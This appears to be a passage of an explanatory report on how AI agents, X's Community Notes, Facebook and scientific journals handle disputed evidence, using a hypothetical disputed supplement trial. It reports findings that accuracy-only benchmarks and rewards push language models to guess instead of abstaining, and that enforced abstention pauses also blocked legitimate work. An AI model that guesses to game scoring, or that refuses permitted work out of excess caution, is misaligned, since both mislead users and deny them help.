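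A disputed trial is neither verified nor known to be false, so under this rule the agent could put its finding in an internal draft but not send it to patients. That seems a sensible default, but it doesn't account for how likely the finding is to be true or how much is at stake. It would also block the irreversible step forever if nobody settled the dispute.

Health agencies face a larger version of this choice when they decide whether to approve a treatment while research continues or withhold a decision until the results are in. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* favours withholding when there are large irrecoverable costs, or when reversing an approval would mean rewriting clinical guidelines and switching patients to another treatment. However, patients may receive an inferior treatment in the meantime.

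### Options between acting and abstaining

The agent can avoid most of the harm from delay by issuing the sheet without the finding and setting a date to recheck the journal's notice. If the agent's belief in the finding is 0.50 and it has a 10% chance of learning the truth by that date, this option is worth 0.5 minus the effort of the check, compared with −0.5 for holding back the whole sheet.

Looking for independent evidence, which the agent can do without the journal, may be better still. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) contrasts turning one face of a Rubik's cube, which changes the puzzle, with rotating the whole cube, which only shows another side. Searching for a second trial is like rotating the whole cube. Suppose an unconnected team ran one, and it has the same 0.5 chance of being reliable. A positive result would raise the agent's belief from 0.50 to 0.70, where including the finding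 is worth 4. A negative result would lower it to 0.30, and the agent would leave the finding out. The two results are equally likely, so reading the second trial is worth 2 on average, before subtracting the time and effort of the search.

A chatbot can also ask the user whether they already take blood pressure medicine. The answer won't settle whether the trial's data are sound, but it helps the chatbot judge how much harm a mistake would do. Questions take up people's time, though, and *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a good agent as one that finds the few facts that would change its decision. The paper's test calculates each missing fact's value from how much worse the plan could be without it.

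Sometimes it is easier to act and let a person correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and learning from the user's correction. The clinic's agent could show a clinician a draft that includes the finding, as long as the clinician sees it before any patient does.

The more useful a chatbot's answer to the undisputed part of a question is, the more cautious it can be about the disputed trial, because the user loses less if it won't say whether the supplement works. If answering the undisputed part lowers c from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold for answering the disputed part rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

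In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) combine several of these options in what they call informed abstention. The agent stops before its next action, names what is missing, and then asks a question, makes one limited check or hands the matter to a person. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Between 75% and 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable, so the pauses also obstructed a fair amount of legitimate work.

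### The case against abstaining

An AI system can harm people by waiting or declining, too. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, which concerns how health systems assess new technology, notes that early adoption may spread harmful care, while delay may deny patients care that later proves effective. *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays* starts from clinical benefit, so anyone who wants to delay a beneficial technology has to justify the delay, for instance by showing that the technology is poor value for money.

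That burden of proof makes sense for a technology with a known benefit, but it suits the supplement badly because the supplement's benefit is in doubt. Acting on bad evidence also hurts people. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* found that more than a dozen Cochrane reviews, which doctors around the world rely on, included numerous papers by authors with several retractions. It concludes that unreliable research in such reviews is almost certainly harming patients every day. Unreliable studies tend to exaggerate benefits, so their errors don't cancel out. Adopting a treatment early can also remove the incentive to find out whether it works.

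Acting and waiting can both hurt people, so the decision requires estimating the harm from each. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* does this for a hypothetical drug. Two more years of research would gain 435.5 years of good health across 5,000 patients, and the delay would lose 127.4. Waiting is clearly better, but only because the research is certain to produce results. If the chance of results were one in four, the same delay would do more harm than good.

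Another objection is that abstention rewards anyone who can start a dispute. If a chatbot stops answering whenever someone files a complaint, a rival company can keep it from using a sound trial just by filing one. This is a strong argument against abstaining merely because a dispute exists, but a weaker one against Chow's rule, which depends on belief. If the company would have filed the same complaint against any trial, the complaint leaves belief at 0.66, and with c at 0.4 the chatbot keeps answering.

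But the rule is vulnerable to manipulation when belief is close to the bar. In the earlier example, a flood of empty complaints lowered belief from 0.66 to 0.64 in a system that did not record who had complained. With c at 0.35 the bar is 0.65, so the drop would make the chatbot decline to answer. Such a campaign achieves less if the chatbot withholds only the disputed point. But never abstaining would help anyone who can get a fraudulent trial published.

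Users who get no answer may also turn to something worse, such as the supplement seller's website. In Chow's terms, this is a reason to think c is high. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining vary from case to case, which seems right here. If users whom the chatbot turns away end up with the wrong answer half the time, c is 0.5, the gap between the two bars closes, and the chatbot should always give whichever answer is more likely. A better response is to lower c by explaining the dispute and suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist.

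### Tests and training that reward guessing

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An abstention then scores the same as an error, so c is 1, Chow's bar is 0, and guessing is always the best strategy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai and colleagues (2026), proves that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer. Only one of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that one gave very little.

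Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how misleading such scores can be. On 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, with 20.6% correct to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. These questions have settled answers that a model may not remember, whereas a model can remember a disputed trial perfectly and still have good reason to hold back.

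Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when the scoring deducted a point for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the required confidence is explicit. Four leading models of the time abstained more when the stated confidence threshold was higher, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

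Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A model that often abstains may therefore be reacting to the wording rather than the threshold.

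Tests of agents have the same flaw. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of AgentBench, whose database tasks compare only the final state of a table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

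Training can also encourage a model to guess rather than abstain. In *TruthRL* (2025), rewarding only right answers quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while a three-way reward that ranked abstaining above a wrong answer preserved it. *KARL* (2026) likewise found that a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. It also found that fixed three-way rewards can teach a model to give up too easily. The training examples that most influence abstention are those in which the model's attempts are all either wrong answers or abstentions, and in those examples abstaining always earns the higher reward.

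The size of the reward therefore matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded an admission of uncertainty as highly as a right answer. Although a model could in theory earn full marks by never answering, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper attributes this to the model making the smallest change that earned the reward, which was to keep the answers it was confident about.

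Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the component raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the component still beat the filter but scored worse than never answering. Moon had similar trouble with a confidence threshold applied outside the model. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than offering "I abstain" as an option. Developers who want a system to abstain sensibly on disputed medical trials should therefore calibrate it on such trials.

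## How does Community Notes handle a correction that raters have not agreed on?

Community Notes, the system through which users of X correct misleading posts, does not show the public most of the corrections people propose. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Users write short notes on posts, and other users rate the notes. According to X's help page, the public sees a note only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Until then, ordinary readers see the post without the note. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers have measured the drawbacks of this policy.

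### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Suppose a popular post on X claims that the disputed trial proves the supplement lowers blood pressure. A reader wants to attach a note saying the journal has issued an expression of concern.

To rate or write notes, a reader first has to join the programme, which requires an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules, according to Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that they gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't. They can write notes once their score reaches 5. Other users can request a note on a post, and after enough requests X alerts contributors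 whose past notes did well.

According to X's developer documentation, a note can be at most 280 characters long and must link to a source. For the supplement post, the obvious link is the journal's notice.

A new note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They can rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a note needs at least five ratings before X considers displaying it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice it needs about ten. The scoring code excludes ratings from people who have rated fewer than ten notes and from those who persistently diverge from the consensus.

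Since March 2025, X has waited 30 minutes before showing any note that qualifies as Helpful, so that it can collect more ratings. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status. X then displays the note under the post but keeps recalculating its score, so the note can later disappear. X locks a note's status two weeks after it is written, so many notes stay at "Needs More Ratings" permanently.

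### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Until 28 February 2022, X displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive and classed it as unhelpful if 29% or fewer were. Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side and reject those by opponents, so one large group could get a note displayed without support from other contributors.

The bridging algorithm that replaced this rule estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters simply liking what their side likes, and discounts that part. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give the formula at the core of the published code. It predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

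predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is the rater's leniency, or how readily they rate notes as helpful. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The term i_n is the helpfulness of the note itself, once the other terms are accounted for. X displays the note if i_n is at least 0.40, classes it as Not Helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower, and leaves it undecided in between. X's full system adds other models and checks.

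The algorithm uses a large table of past ratings to infer which side each rater is on. *Community Notes by X* explains that ratings are coded as 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. The algorithm searches for the values of the model's terms that best reproduce the table. It also penalises large values, by 0.15 times the square of i_n but only 0.03 times the square of f_n. So when a note's popularity could be due to either its quality or its viewpoint, the algorithm mostly attributes it to viewpoint.

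In the case of the supplement note, suppose raters fall into two groups, A and B, that have usually disagreed in the past, and the supplement is popular in group B. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the overall average at 0.5, every rater's leniency at 0, and the viewpoints at +1 for group A and −1 for group B. The real algorithm estimates all of these values together.

| Ratings on the supplement note | Share helpful | Old voting rule | i_n | Bridging algorithm |
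|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from A, all Helpful | 100% | Displayed | 0.08 | Undecided |
| 18 from A, all Helpful; 2 from B, both Not Helpful | 90% | Displayed | 0.02 | Undecided |
| 10 from A, all Helpful; 10 from B, all Not Helpful | 50% | Undecided | 0.00 | Undecided |
| 5 from A and 5 from B, all Helpful | 100% | Displayed | 0.43 | Displayed |

In the top row, every rating is 0.5 above the average, and the formula has to divide that 0.5 between i_n and f_n. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n, so the best fit gives i_n about a sixth of the total, or 0.08. In the bottom row, viewpoint can't explain approval from both groups, so i_n has to account for nearly all of that approval.

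The table also shows that group B can block the note by rating it Not Helpful or by ignoring it. In either case, unanimous approval from group A isn't enough, however large that group is.

The core model gives each rater only one viewpoint number, which reflects whichever division best explains ratings across the whole site. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared these numbers with separate data on political ideology in 13 countries and found that they capture the main polarising division in each. If people who like supplements and people who distrust them are equally common on both political sides, the core model won't separate them. Agreement "across viewpoints" on a medical post may then mean that left and right agree, even though people on opposite sides of the medical question still don't.

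### An undecided note leaves the post unchallenged

A chatbot that abstains on the supplement withholds a claim, whereas X withholds the challenge to a claim when it doesn't show a note. The post keeps its full reach and looks exactly like one that nobody has questioned. Some readers may take the lack of a note as a sign that the post is accurate, which is a version of the implied truth effect.

Raters usually don't reach agreement on a note. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 30,791 English-language notes written up to August 2025 on health posts, including posts about supplements. Of these, 87.9% never got beyond "Needs More Ratings". Contributors had agreed that 2,971 notes were Helpful and 742 were Not Helpful.

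Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a similarly low rate across all topics. Of about 1.8 million notes up to July 2025, 11.5% reached agreement on publication. The rate per post is slightly higher because a post can attract several notes. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note end up displaying one.

Some undecided notes are mistaken, some duplicate a better note on the same post, and some are not corrections at all, so the share of notes left undecided, nearly nine in ten, is not the share of valid corrections that are lost. Contributors also write notes to argue that a post needs no note, often in reply to another contributor's correction. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 69% of posts had notes that disagreed about whether the post was misleading.

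An undecided note may also have had too little attention to count as disputed. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings and so had almost no chance of being displayed. X gives the same status to a note that six people have seen and to one that has split hundreds of raters evenly. The difference matters for an AI system because the first note is closer to unverified, while the second may be genuinely disputed.

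### Slow notes and vanishing notes

The notes that succeed often arrive late. In the health sample, the median time from a post's publication to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the first verdict on that note took another 7.2 hours. For the slowest tenth of posts, the first note took more than two days. Across all topics, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report an average of 65.7 hours between a post and the publication of its note, for notes written from January 2023 to May 2025. That average is much higher than the health median partly because a few very slow notes can raise it substantially. By comparison, a post on X collects half its reposts in about six hours, according to research that Bertani and colleagues cite.

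Notes clearly have an effect once they appear. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. X eventually displayed notes on 6,753 of them. For each of those, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that their combined views, likes, replies and reposts closely tracked those of the noted post until its note went up. The estimated effect of the note is the gap that opened afterwards.

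| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The difference between the columns comes from delay. The two repost figures imply that when a note appeared, the post already had about three quarters of the reposts it would have had without one. The comparison posts also had proposed notes, so the study measures the effect of displaying a note, which is the decision that matters here. It can't completely rule out that posts whose notes were displayed were more obviously false and would have faded faster anyway. However, the researchers tested their method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour early, and they found no effect during that hour.

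A note can also disappear after X displays it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, analysed 437,396 notes with ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, but 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their Helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential accounts. They also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors.

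The researchers also found that the number of ratings jumped when a note went public. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while people whose past ratings were opposed became more negative. When the researchers recalculated the outcomes without this shift, they found that negative ratings from opponents were a substantial part of why notes disappeared.

That pattern has at least two possible explanations. A note's early raters may be unusually interested or agreeable, in which case the later ratings are a fairer test. Or the post's supporters may set out to remove the note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an example of the second. A user called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine that had no credible evidence behind it. A note refuting it became Helpful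 in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it was back at "Needs More Ratings". The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

X introduced its longer waiting period after the data in Chuai and colleagues' study ended, so the share of notes that disappears may now be lower. But the change also delays good notes. X had previously set its predictive model to delay at most 25% of the notes that would have kept their Helpful status, and it raised that limit to 60%.

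### What AI note writers changed

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. These systems receive lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. An AI system can research a post and submit a note, but it can't put the note on display by itself. People rate the note in the usual way.

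Miller and colleagues measured the results over four weeks in June 2026. The biggest AI writer, which their team runs, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note from a human writer. The number of notes newly displayed each day, from human and AI writers combined, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI probably accounts for much of that increase, though X was also changing in other ways.

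AI writers are also quick. When both the team's AI writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the AI note came first 60% of the time. The AI writer still has to wait for a user to raise a question about a post before it can start, and the median post in the largest of X's lists was about three hours old.

Raters still seldom agree on a note. Depending on the list, only about 8% to 10% of the posts on which the team's writer submitted notes ended up displaying one of them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field test of a different AI writer, found that 13% of its notes were displayed, compared with 18% of human notes. The AI notes were posted later and so collected fewer ratings, which means this comparison doesn't show that they were worse. The same AI writer had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers, many of whom rarely get a note displayed.

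X's rules also give AI writers a reason to avoid disputes. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by its total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A note that gets many ratings but splits the raters counts only toward the total, so it lowers a positive hit rate. The team's own writer goes further by using a model trained to predict which drafts raters will find helpful and discarding the rest. Another model monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three if the note seems likely to fail.

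These measures save volunteers' time, and the team's writer produced 52% of displayed notes using only 22% of all ratings. But the measures also favor notes that raters will accept. An accurate note that will split raters may never get written, or may disappear before many people see it. AI has made Community Notes considerably better at correcting mistakes that people can agree on, such as a photograph from the wrong year, but it has probably done much less for divisive claims.

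### Whether agreement is a good test

The bridging rule is meant to make a correction hard to dismiss as partisan by requiring approval from people on both sides. Nudo and colleagues cite research finding that people across the political spectrum generally trust community-written notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers. Part of this trust may come from the notes' content, because a note explains what is wrong, while a label may just say "false". Miller and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs credit the tailored explanation. It is therefore unclear how much the agreement itself adds to people's trust.

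The rule may also improve how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before X introduced the bridging algorithm with the seven months after. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods. X had put a banner in the rating screen explaining that a majority was no longer enough, which gave contributors a reason to look for notes the other side could accept. But the share of clearly negative relationships between raters and note writers rose from 32% to 39%. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

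Displayed notes also seem to be fairly accurate, although the evidence is mixed. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. But when Wu and colleagues used language models to check the relevance, accuracy and usefulness of health notes that the crowd had rated Helpful, only 73% passed. They think raters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy. However, language models also make mistakes, and a note could fail the check without being false.

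The main criticism is that the rule works worst on the most divisive claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, and concluded that the system under-moderates polarising content by design. Notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were systematically less likely than other notes to be shown publicly.

The algorithm is working as its designers intended in these cases. If it displayed notes that only one side supported, it would return to the old voting rule. But agreement about a correction doesn't determine whether it is true, and a false claim can stay uncorrected because one side badly wants to believe it.

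Whether a note is displayed can also depend on very few people. Nudo and colleagues examined about 184 million ratings from January 2021 to December 2025 and found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of them. The most active raters were also more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm without some of these raters, the set of displayed notes changed substantially, and a few dozen users determined whether many of the notes were displayed.

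X could flag a post while its note is undecided, with a line such as "Contributors disagree about a proposed correction." Readers would then know that someone has objected. But any contributor could put a warning on any post by proposing a note, and political campaigns would surely take advantage. It seems more defensible to show the line only when many raters from both sides have rated a note and still disagree, which would exclude notes that hardly anyone has seen.

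Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board, describes the company's January 2025 decision to end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to user-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta started with X's algorithm and now combines separate scores for helpfulness and consensus. As on X, a note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. The November 2026 midterms were the first national US election since Meta's decision. Under its rule, a post about the midterms that split contributors would have carried neither a note nor a label from the old fact-checking programme.

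Meta's *Community Notes* page says that the company is also testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to keep professional fact-checking until it is confident that notes work well. So for now, a missing correction means something different on Facebook in Mexico than in the United States.

### What a missing note tells an AI system

Suppose a chatbot finds no note on the supplement post, which it had given a 0.30 probability of being misleading before it checked. Suppose also that X displays notes on 10% of misleading posts and 1% of accurate ones. These figures are made up, but the 10% fits how rarely notes get displayed. By Bayes' rule, finding no note should lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.28, while finding a displayed note should raise it to 0.81.

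A missing note is therefore almost no evidence that a post is accurate, while a displayed note is fairly strong evidence that a post is misleading. A missing note means even less if the post is only an hour old, because a note has hardly had time to appear, or if the topic is divisive, because X displays fewer notes on misleading posts about such topics. A chatbot is wrong to treat "no Community Note" as a sign that a post has passed a check, because for most posts no check was ever completed.

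An AI system can do better than an ordinary reader here because it can look up the undecided notes. X releases them as public data, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes a search tool that includes notes the public can't yet see on X. Miller and colleagues report that data on notes' status come out with a 48-hour delay, so looking them up works badly for breaking news but should work well for a post that has been circulating for weeks.

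The existence of a proposed note shouldn't count for much, because thousands of people can write one and notes on the same post often contradict each other. The ratings are more informative. A note with only four ratings hasn't really been tested. If a note has hundreds and raters have split along their usual lines, the topic is divisive, but the split may reveal little about who is right. A note that raters on both sides have called unhelpful probably has something wrong with it, although the problem may be its tone or relevance rather than its facts.

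The most useful part of an undecided note is usually its link. The note on the supplement post links to the journal's expression of concern, and the clinic's agent can open that page and confirm that the notice exists and covers this trial. The agent should then treat the trial as disputed because the journal itself has raised a credible challenge, regardless of how many ratings the note has or whether X ever displays it.

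The link is equally worth checking when X does display the note. An agent that relies only on the note's Helpful status may have to revise its answer when that status changes, which Chuai and colleagues' figures suggest happens often. Hostile ratings on X, however numerous, give the agent no reason to change an answer based on the journal's notice.

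## How have Facebook, scientific journals and Wikipedia treated material under question?

For years Facebook showed some posts to fewer people before anyone had checked them, which is a form of downweighting. X, by contrast, leaves a post alone until raters agree on a correction. Scientific journals flag a questioned paper by leaving it online and attaching a notice. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of how far they trust particular publications and use it mainly to decide when to avoid using a source, which is closer to abstention.

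### Facebook's demotion before review

Meta, which owns Facebook, still uses independent fact-checking organisations to rate posts outside the United States. Under its policy *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, Meta labels posts rated false, altered or partly false and shows them to fewer people. It also sends the fact-checkers content that it predicts to be misinformation, and may show that content lower in people's feeds until the fact-checkers review it.

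A demoted post stays online, but fewer people see it. It also looks like any other post, because Meta adds warning labels only after a rating. If Meta demoted a post about the supplement trial, readers would see no sign that anyone doubted it, and the person who wrote it might notice only that it had attracted little interest.

The case for demoting a post before fact-checkers review it is that fact-checking takes time and a false post can spread widely in the first few hours. Demotion limits the damage if the post is false. If the post turns out to be accurate, Meta can lift the demotion, and in theory the post has lost little.

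The best-known test of that theory came on 14 October 2020, about three weeks before the US presidential election, when the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had purportedly belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Fox News reports that Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, announced on Twitter the same day that the story was eligible for fact-checking and that Facebook was reducing its distribution in the meantime. The fact-checkers did not rate the story, and Facebook lifted the demotion.

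Facebook confirmed to Fox News that people, not software, had made the decision. Internal documents obtained by the Guardian show that staff could refer a popular website's story to fact-checkers by hand, "with or without temporary demotion". The story had to be eligible and important, with some outside sign that it was false. Facebook normally treated the most popular sites more leniently because it assumed they were unlikely to spread misinformation.

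Facebook's stated reason was that the FBI had warned of possible "hack-and-leak" operations. The warning was a reason to ask who had supplied the emails, but a weaker reason to doubt that they were genuine, because hackers can leak real documents.

Critics objected at once. Abril (2020), in *Facebook is now an arbiter of truth*, pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had repeatedly said the company should not play that role. Four years later, a letter from the Office of Representative Meuser (2024), a Republican member of Congress, argued that the demotion had limited the open exchange of information and might have affected the election. Nobody knows whether it changed any votes, but the complaint doesn't depend on that, because Facebook reduced the story's audience shortly before people voted and never received the verdict it was waiting for.

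Lifting the demotion could not fully undo its effect, either. A post on X collects half its reposts in about six hours. If Facebook shares followed the same pattern, with half of the remaining shares arriving in each further six hours, about 94% would come within a day, so a one-day demotion would cover nearly all of a post's active life. The loss was probably smaller in this case because a political scandal stays in the news longer and people could read about it elsewhere.

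In an August 2024 letter to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg wrote that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story" (Meta, 2024). By then, Meta no longer temporarily demoted content in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), the committee's Republicans listed the episode alongside the Biden administration's pressure on Facebook over COVID-19 posts. The two matters were separate, since the FBI gave its warning in 2020, during the Trump administration (The Hill, *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter*).

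One bad outcome doesn't show that the practice was a mistake. If Facebook demoted only stories with a 70% chance of being false, it would still wrongly demote about three in ten, and the demotions might do more good than harm overall. An interim penalty that lasts until a verdict seems harder to defend when nobody is required to reach one.

Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025) explains that in the United States, the company would stop demoting even posts that fact-checkers had rated, as it moved to Community Notes. It could still reduce the spread of certain hoaxes, such as some commercial ones. Elsewhere, Meta can demote a post before and after fact-checkers rate it. It also keeps rated posts out of recommendations and advertisements, and if people repeatedly share false content, it can show all their posts lower for 90 days.

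### Expressions of concern in journals

COPE, the charity that advises journals, says in its 2025 guidance that a concern should be substantial and credible to warrant a notice. Retraction Watch reports that, under the guidance, journals should publish one if resolving a credible concern will take "some time (eg several months)".

Science Editor lists the situations that qualify for a warning to readers. The evidence of misconduct may be inconclusive, or the authors' institution may still be investigating or have refused to investigate. The authors may be unable to supply information immediately, or nobody may now be able to resolve a breach of journal policy. If the supplement trial's researchers said they needed six months to retrieve their raw data, the journal should warn readers immediately.

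The guidance allows the editors to end the process by deciding that the paper needs no change, by correcting or retracting it, or by concluding that they cannot resolve the concern.

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains that editors judge whether a paper is credible, while institutions judge whether its authors are to blame. An editor who is confident that a paper is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the institution. An AI system can also judge a trial's reliability separately from blame, because fraud and spreadsheet errors can both make its data unusable.

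Journals are slow to issue expressions of concern and seldom lift them. Between March 2013 and February 2020, critics reported 463 papers by two research groups to 142 journals. By December 2021, the journals had attached expressions of concern to 95 of them, a median of 10.4 months after the report. They had retracted another 83 without one, after a median of 13.1 months. The median expression of concern therefore came less than three months sooner than the median retraction.

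Journals later retracted 29 of the 95 papers with notices, a median of 5.4 months after the notice. The other 66 papers still had their notices after a median of 18.1 months.

Retractions that follow a notice tend to come fairly soon. In Vaught and colleagues' study, 57 of the 62 retractions with usable dates came within two years of the notice, although many of the notices were too recent for slower retractions to have happened yet. If the notice on the supplement trial is four years old, a retraction is probably less likely than it was at first. The journal may have stopped looking, so the lower chance of retraction doesn't mean the trial has passed an inspection.

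Critics complain that a journal's expression of concern can take the place of a decision. Vaught and colleagues examined 99 papers that received these notices between August 2014 and August 2016, and for 28 of them the notice appeared to be the end of the journal's investigation. In its 2018 discussion paper *Expressions of Concern*, COPE asked whether journals should separate interim notices from final ones. One commenter thought a journal should always either lift a notice or replace it with something stronger.

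If the raw data no longer exist, the editors may have no fair way to clear or retract the paper, and a permanent warning is better than none. But notices with the same title can then mean either that the editors are still investigating or that they have given up. An AI system has to read the notice to find out which, and notices don't always make it clear.

COPE has set no deadline for a decision. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed varies too widely. Andrew Grey, who has investigated many suspect papers, called the guidance on timing too vague and argued that a journal should publish a retraction within a few weeks of deciding on it. A firm deadline might not help much on its own, since COPE is not a regulator.

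Editors also have reasons to hesitate. COPE's 2018 paper warned that a notice based on inconclusive evidence might be unfair to the authors. One commenter thought editors delayed because the word "concern" implies something is wrong and people saw the notice as a "mini-retraction". The commenter suggested a neutral editor's note, which a journal could post early and update quickly. COPE has partly addressed the complaint by separating its guidance on these notices from its guidance on retractions, but kept the name.

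Journals also differ greatly in how readily they issue the notices. Among publishers that received more than ten reports about the two research groups, the share of reported papers that got a notice ranged from 0% to 82%. The lack of a notice on the supplement trial may therefore reflect its publisher's practice more than the trial's reliability.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Scientific Misconduct* that when a paper is fraudulent, editors cannot assume its author's earlier work is valid. Editors can ask the author's institution to vouch for that work, or they can retract it or announce that its validity is uncertain. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a second trial by the same doubtful team added less evidence than an independent trial.

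### Whether notices change what researchers cite

Warnings do little good if researchers keep building on the paper. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes how Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland tested this by tracking citations to 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. The four had reported the researcher's work to the journals in 2019.

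| What the journal had done | Papers |
|---|---|
| Retracted the paper | 23 |
| Published an expression of concern | 38 |
| Published some other editorial notice | 41 |
| Nothing | 70 |

Citations rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and then fell. The pattern was similar whether or not a paper had a notice, and the researchers found little evidence that any kind of notice, including a retraction, had a meaningful effect.

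The comparison with unflagged papers is important because notices came an average of five years after publication, about when citations peak anyway. Someone who looked only at the flagged papers would see citations fall after the notice and might conclude that the notice caused the drop.

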